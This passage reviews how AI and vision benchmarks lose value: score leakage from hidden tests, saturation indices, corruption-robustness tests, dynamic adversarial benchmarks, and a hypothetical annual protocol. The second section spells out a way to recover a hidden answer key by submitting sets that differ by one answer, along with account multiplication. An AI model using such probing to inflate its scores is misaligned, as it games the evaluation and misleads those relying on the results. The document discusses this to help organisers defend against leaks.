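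A hidden test still leaks information through its scores. Four ARC-AGI competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores. They consider this a substantial risk but do not measure how much it inflated results. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites this case to warn designers of satellite-image contests about gradual leaks. The second version of ARC-AGI uses one hidden set for interim scores and another only for final scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the interim puzzles have already passed through commercial companies' servers, which carries some risk of a leak.

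Submission limits slow this kind of leak. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) keeps the answers to 70 physics problems on a server that accepts only complete sets of answers, returns only the overall accuracy and allows ten submissions per account per day. This limit is still loose for such a small test. A developer could submit a full set, then replace one answer at a time with a deliberately wrong one and check whether the score drops. After 71 submissions, or eight days with one account, the developer would know which of the 70 original answers were right.

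Developers can also open more accounts. The organisers of several computer-vision contests suspected some competitors of doing this, but could not prove it and took no action (*Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, 2025).

Coarser feedback offers some protection even when submissions are frequent. If the physics server reported only improvements of five points or more, as the Ladder would, changing one answer would usually not change the reported score. This may do little harm to honest developers, since AI agents that received one bit of feedback per submission did as well as agents that saw full scores. However, developers would learn less about what their model gets wrong.

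### The saturation study and private tests

Akhtar and colleagues examined whether private tests stay useful for longer. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here SE is the standard error of the gap, calculated using the square root of the number of test items in place of the number itself. The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The gap is 1 point and SE is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. If the formula used 500 instead of its square root, the index would be 0.14.

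The index was at least 0.7, which counts as high, for 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks, including 42.9% of those released within the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included other benchmark properties, age and test size were most consistently associated with saturation. The association with size follows partly from the formula. If a test becomes four times as large and the scores stay the same, R² doubles and an index of 0.7 falls to 0.49.

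Private tests showed no reliable advantage, and Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to depend on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

The index also measures something other than overfitting. Five models that have all mastered a task will tie even on a secret test. If one model has trained on the answers to a public test and scores 99% while the fifth-best scores 80%, the index will be close to zero. To find out whether secrecy prevents overfitting, researchers would have to compare scores on old private and public tests with scores on fresh questions of the same kind, which the study did not do.

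### Final tests of a different kind

A secret set of photographs with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions would protect only against adaptive overfitting. To detect tuning to the corruptions themselves, organisers need a final test with corruption types that look different from those used in development, as Mintun and colleagues argued. Similarly, a final test of robustness to attacks needs attacks that differ from those used in development.

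*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public and hidden scores in a contest for AI agents. One team had its agent repeatedly review and rewrite its answers, and another instructed its agent not to invent facts. Both scored well on the public scenarios but 18 and 26 points lower, respectively, on the hidden ones. The paper tentatively suggests that these measures suppressed errors common in the public scenarios but introduced others. On the hidden scenarios, one entry would have overtaken several that had scored 18 points higher in public.

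The main difficulty is finding new distortion types. Mintun and colleagues chose their ten from only 30 candidates, and a type is no longer unforeseen once researchers publish it. For models trained on web images, the types must also be rare online, which is why LAION-C uses such artificial distortions.

Organisers should also report results for each shift separately. An average would have hidden that three of ten corruption types accounted for most of the gain from DeepAugment with AugMix. Separate scores let users give more weight to the shifts that matter in their application, but developers also learn more about the test from them. Allouah and Duchi's results on multi-criteria feedback suggest that this can weaken a leaderboard's protection considerably. Organisers can avoid this conflict by publishing very little during development and everything once all teams have submitted their final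 models, when nobody can use the details to change them.

### Renewing the test

Replacing the test images removes any advantage developers gained from the old ones, but it does not keep a benchmark difficult. LiveBench receives regular updates to limit training exposure, yet Akhtar and colleagues calculate a saturation index of 0.99 for it, with the top models scoring only about 79%. LiveCodeBench, which also receives updates, has an index of 0.77.

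Replacing a benchmark with a new version also makes it harder to compare scores over time. OpenAI's o3 model at its medium setting scored 53% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 3% on the second. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as mostly noise, so at first the second version could hardly be used to rank models. A year later, the system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* had reached 72.9% on it. Organisers can link scores on two versions by running the same reference models on both, but this works only if those models score well above chance on each.

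Organisers can also add images without discarding the old ones. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, built two growing collections, Lifelong-CIFAR10 and Lifelong-ImageNet, with 1.69 and 1.98 million test images. Running about 31,000 models on the first collection and 167 on the second would take about 180 days on one graphics processor. Their shortcut takes five hours:

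1. Rank the images from easy to hard by how many earlier models labelled them correctly.
2. Test the new model on a small sample spread evenly across the ranking.
3. Find the point in the ranking that best separates its correct answers from its errors.
4. Predict that it is right on every easier image and wrong on every harder one.

With 100 sampled images, the predictions are wrong for about 15% to 17% of individual images. The method assumes that all models find the same images difficult, which Prabhu and colleagues consider its main limitation, and this could be a serious problem for robustness tests. For example, a network trained on noisy images may correctly classify noisy images that most other networks get wrong but fail on slightly blurred ones, and a single ranking of images by difficulty cannot account for both results.

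### Tests generated for a particular use

A hospital and a satellite company face different image problems, so both may learn little from a general corruption benchmark. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepBench, which tailors the corruptions to the setting. The user describes the setting, and a language model, GPT-4o, chooses suitable corruptions from a fixed list and sets their parameters. The software then applies them to the user's own images.

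DeepBench does not need labels. It can measure how often a corruption changes the model's answer. For an image x and K corrupted copies c₁(x), …, c_K(x), the flip rate is

flip rate = (number of copies for which f(c_k(x)) ≠ f(x)) / K

where f(x) is the model's answer for the original image. A low rate shows consistency, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. A model that calls every picture a cat has a flip rate of zero.

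Koddenbrock and colleagues asked GPT-4o for corruptions ten times in each of six domains, including medical images, driving and factory inspection, and kept those it chose in most runs. The choices were fairly stable and often sensible, such as clouds for satellite pictures. This is limited evidence of quality because they had set GPT-4o to vary its answers as little as possible and compared its choices with their own lists of obviously relevant and implausible corruptions, without checking which problems occur in real hospitals or factories.

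Of the three image models tested, CLIP was the most robust overall, but SigLIP lost less accuracy in some domains. A single general ranking could therefore mislead some users.

DeepBench uses GPT-4o to choose corruptions for the user's domain from a public list. A developer who does not know the domain has less opportunity to overfit a model to the chosen corruptions. But the developer could train on the whole list, and GPT-4o chose brightness, contrast and rotation in nearly every domain. DeepBench is better suited to checking a model for a known use than to measuring robustness to unforeseen shifts.

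### Collecting test cases against current models

In a dynamic benchmark, people search for examples that current models get wrong, developers train better models, and the search starts again. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a public platform for this in language research. An annotator writes a sentence or question that might mislead the model and sees the model's answer immediately. Other people then check that the example is valid. Each round provides new test examples and training data.

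On the first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the annotators' examples caused confirmed model errors. The last model from the platform's four-round hate-speech project made fewer errors than earlier ones. It also scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the improvement was not confined to the annotators' examples.

Finding failures takes more effort as models improve. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds of 550 examples each. Annotators fooled a fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but a regularly updated one less and less often. Kiela and colleagues put the cost at about $1.00 per confirmed example in an earlier dynamic dataset, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary ones. They argue that a longer-lasting test may be worth the price.

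Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may focus on the quirks of one model, a problem that also affected ImageNet-A. Using several different models in the search reduces this problem. New models may also lose abilities that older ones had, so Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all earlier rounds and on good static tests. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* working group has since taken over Dynabench.

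### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied whether repeated rounds keep producing better models. They assume that annotators can find all of a model's errors, and that developers can always build a model that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the data they receive. The first three rounds help a great deal, and the simplest case shows why:

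1. The first model trains on ordinary data and is wrong on at most ε of it.
2. The second trains on a mixture, half ordinary data and half the first model's errors. It can be wrong on at most 2ε of those errors, so both models fail together on at most 2ε² of ordinary data.
3. The third trains on equal parts of ordinary data, the first model's errors and the second model's errors. By the same reasoning, it shares at most 3ε² with the first model and 6ε² with the second.
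4. A majority vote of the three fails only where at least two are wrong, which is at most 11ε².

If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of ordinary data.

More rounds may bring no further improvement. As errors from more models enter the mixture, each model's errors make up a smaller share of it. A new model can then fail on many examples that earlier models had learned to handle and still be wrong on only a fraction ε of the mixture. Shirali and colleagues prove that this forgetting can keep the error of any weighted vote of the models at or above ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow.

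The proof shows that a bad sequence of models exists, but good sequences may exist too. To see what happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 images that one network had already labelled correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible. The vote's error levelled off above zero. Runs that started well stayed ahead, and the poor ones did not catch up with more rounds.

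Treating the three-round process as a single step and repeating it three times reduces the error to the order of ε³, but requires nine rounds of data collection in a fixed order. The largest study the researchers knew of had 20 rounds, so repeating the nesting would soon become impractical.

Mislabelled examples are a further problem in dynamic benchmarks because annotators who look for model errors keep finding them. Suppose 4% of images have labels chosen by coin flip between two classes, and a model mislabels 1% of the rest. About two-thirds of its apparent errors are then label noise. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that, when unreliable annotators label the data used to compare models, it is best to collect one label per example. That advice suits an ordinary test set, but in a dynamic benchmark a second opinion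 on each apparent failure is much more valuable.

The stalling result is about building better models from the collected errors, and does not show that new examples misestimate a model's accuracy. But examples chosen for their difficulty do give a poor estimate of average performance, so a dynamic benchmark also needs a random sample of ordinary cases.

### Disclosure and retirement

Disclosure helps readers judge how much overfitting may have raised a score, though it cannot prevent overfitting. For a robustness benchmark, developers should report the augmentations they used, the sources of their training data, the number of configurations they tried and the data they used to choose among them. The number of configurations matters because developers may publish only their best result. *NitiBench+* reports that an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, found that companies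 tested dozens of private versions and published the best.

Some organisers set strict rules. *GNN-CB* (2026), a set of contests for networks that learn from connected data, allows human participants five training runs per task and one final submission per version of the benchmark. They must record every configuration and how they searched for it. The organisers of the visual contests ranked only entries with a technical report, which they used to check validity. These rules are easier to enforce in a contest than on a public benchmark, where organisers have to rely on what developers report and a company may refuse to describe its training data.

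Old benchmarks often fall out of use without a formal decision to retire them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had scored above 80%, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. The companies tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it, and they chose different replacements, so there were few benchmarks on which to compare all three.

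Akhtar and colleagues recommend that organisers decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. A retired robustness test can still be useful for checking whether models have lost abilities, even if it no longer ranks the leading models.

Organisers can also publish a secret test when they retire it, which helps because secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as wrong answers or contaminated data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, nearly all of which were public. An outside group can repeat an evaluation through a scoring server, as the firm Artificial Analysis did for the physics problems, but this would not expose a wrong answer key. Robustness claims also need scrutiny of the models, since outsiders designed the adaptive attacks that corrected several RobustBench scores.

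### An illustrative protocol for a corruption benchmark

The following protocol is a hypothetical, untested example. It assumes 50 teams and a large private collection of labelled photographs, from which the organisers draw every set at random.

| Set | Contents | Access | Use | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 20,000 photographs, 12 known corruption types | Public | Unlimited, including training | Every year |
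| Leaderboard | 20,000 other photographs, the same 12 types | Hidden | One model per team per month | Every year, or at once after a leak |
| Annual test | 20,000 further photographs, the 12 known types and 12 new ones | Hidden until the results appear | One final model per team | Every year |

The year proceeds as follows:

1. The organisers collect about 40 candidate corruptions, including some that should be rare online. They remove any that closely resemble the known types and adjust the rest until a few reference networks find them about as hard as the known ones. They draw the 12 new types at random.
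2. They publish a digital fingerprint of the annual test, so that anyone can later confirm that it did not change.
3. Each month, the leaderboard server runs the submitted models without internet access. It reports only whether a model beat the record by at least one point, and it closes for the year after ten records.
4. Each team submits one final model and declares its augmentations, training data, number of configurations and selection rule.
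5. The organisers run the final models once, then publish the results for every corruption along with the images, labels and code. The annual test becomes the next development set, and the old one moves to an archive.

Because feedback is limited, the organisers can calculate how far leaderboard scores can be from their true values. With 600 submissions and at most ten records, there are about 1.6 × 10²¹ possible histories of feedback. The union bound then guarantees with 95% confidence that every submission's average score is within 3.6 points of its true value for the known corruptions. The final models cannot be changed in response to the annual results, so the organisers can publish 24 scores for each of 50 models and still guarantee that all 1,200 are within 1.6 points of their true values.

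The annual test also helps distinguish the causes of a misleading score. Suppose a reference network has 60% error on both groups of corruptions. A new model has 38% error on the known types with the development photographs, 39% on the same types with the annual photographs, and 50% on the new types. The rise of only one point on new photographs suggests little adaptive overfitting to the development photographs. On the annual test, the model improves on the reference network by 21 points for the known types but only 10 for the new ones. The developers' declaration may show whether tuning or training exposure explains this difference.

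The organisers run the reference networks every year so that readers can compare gains across versions. Models available only through their companies' servers would need a separate set of photographs, because testing them would reveal the images to those companies.

This design requires 40,000 new photographs and 12 new corruptions a year, and the corruptions remain the weakest part of the measurement. If gains vary between corruption types as much as they did for DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar, the average gain over 12 new types has a standard error of 3.7 points. Entering the same model unchanged for three years would test it on 36 new types and reduce the standard error to about two points.
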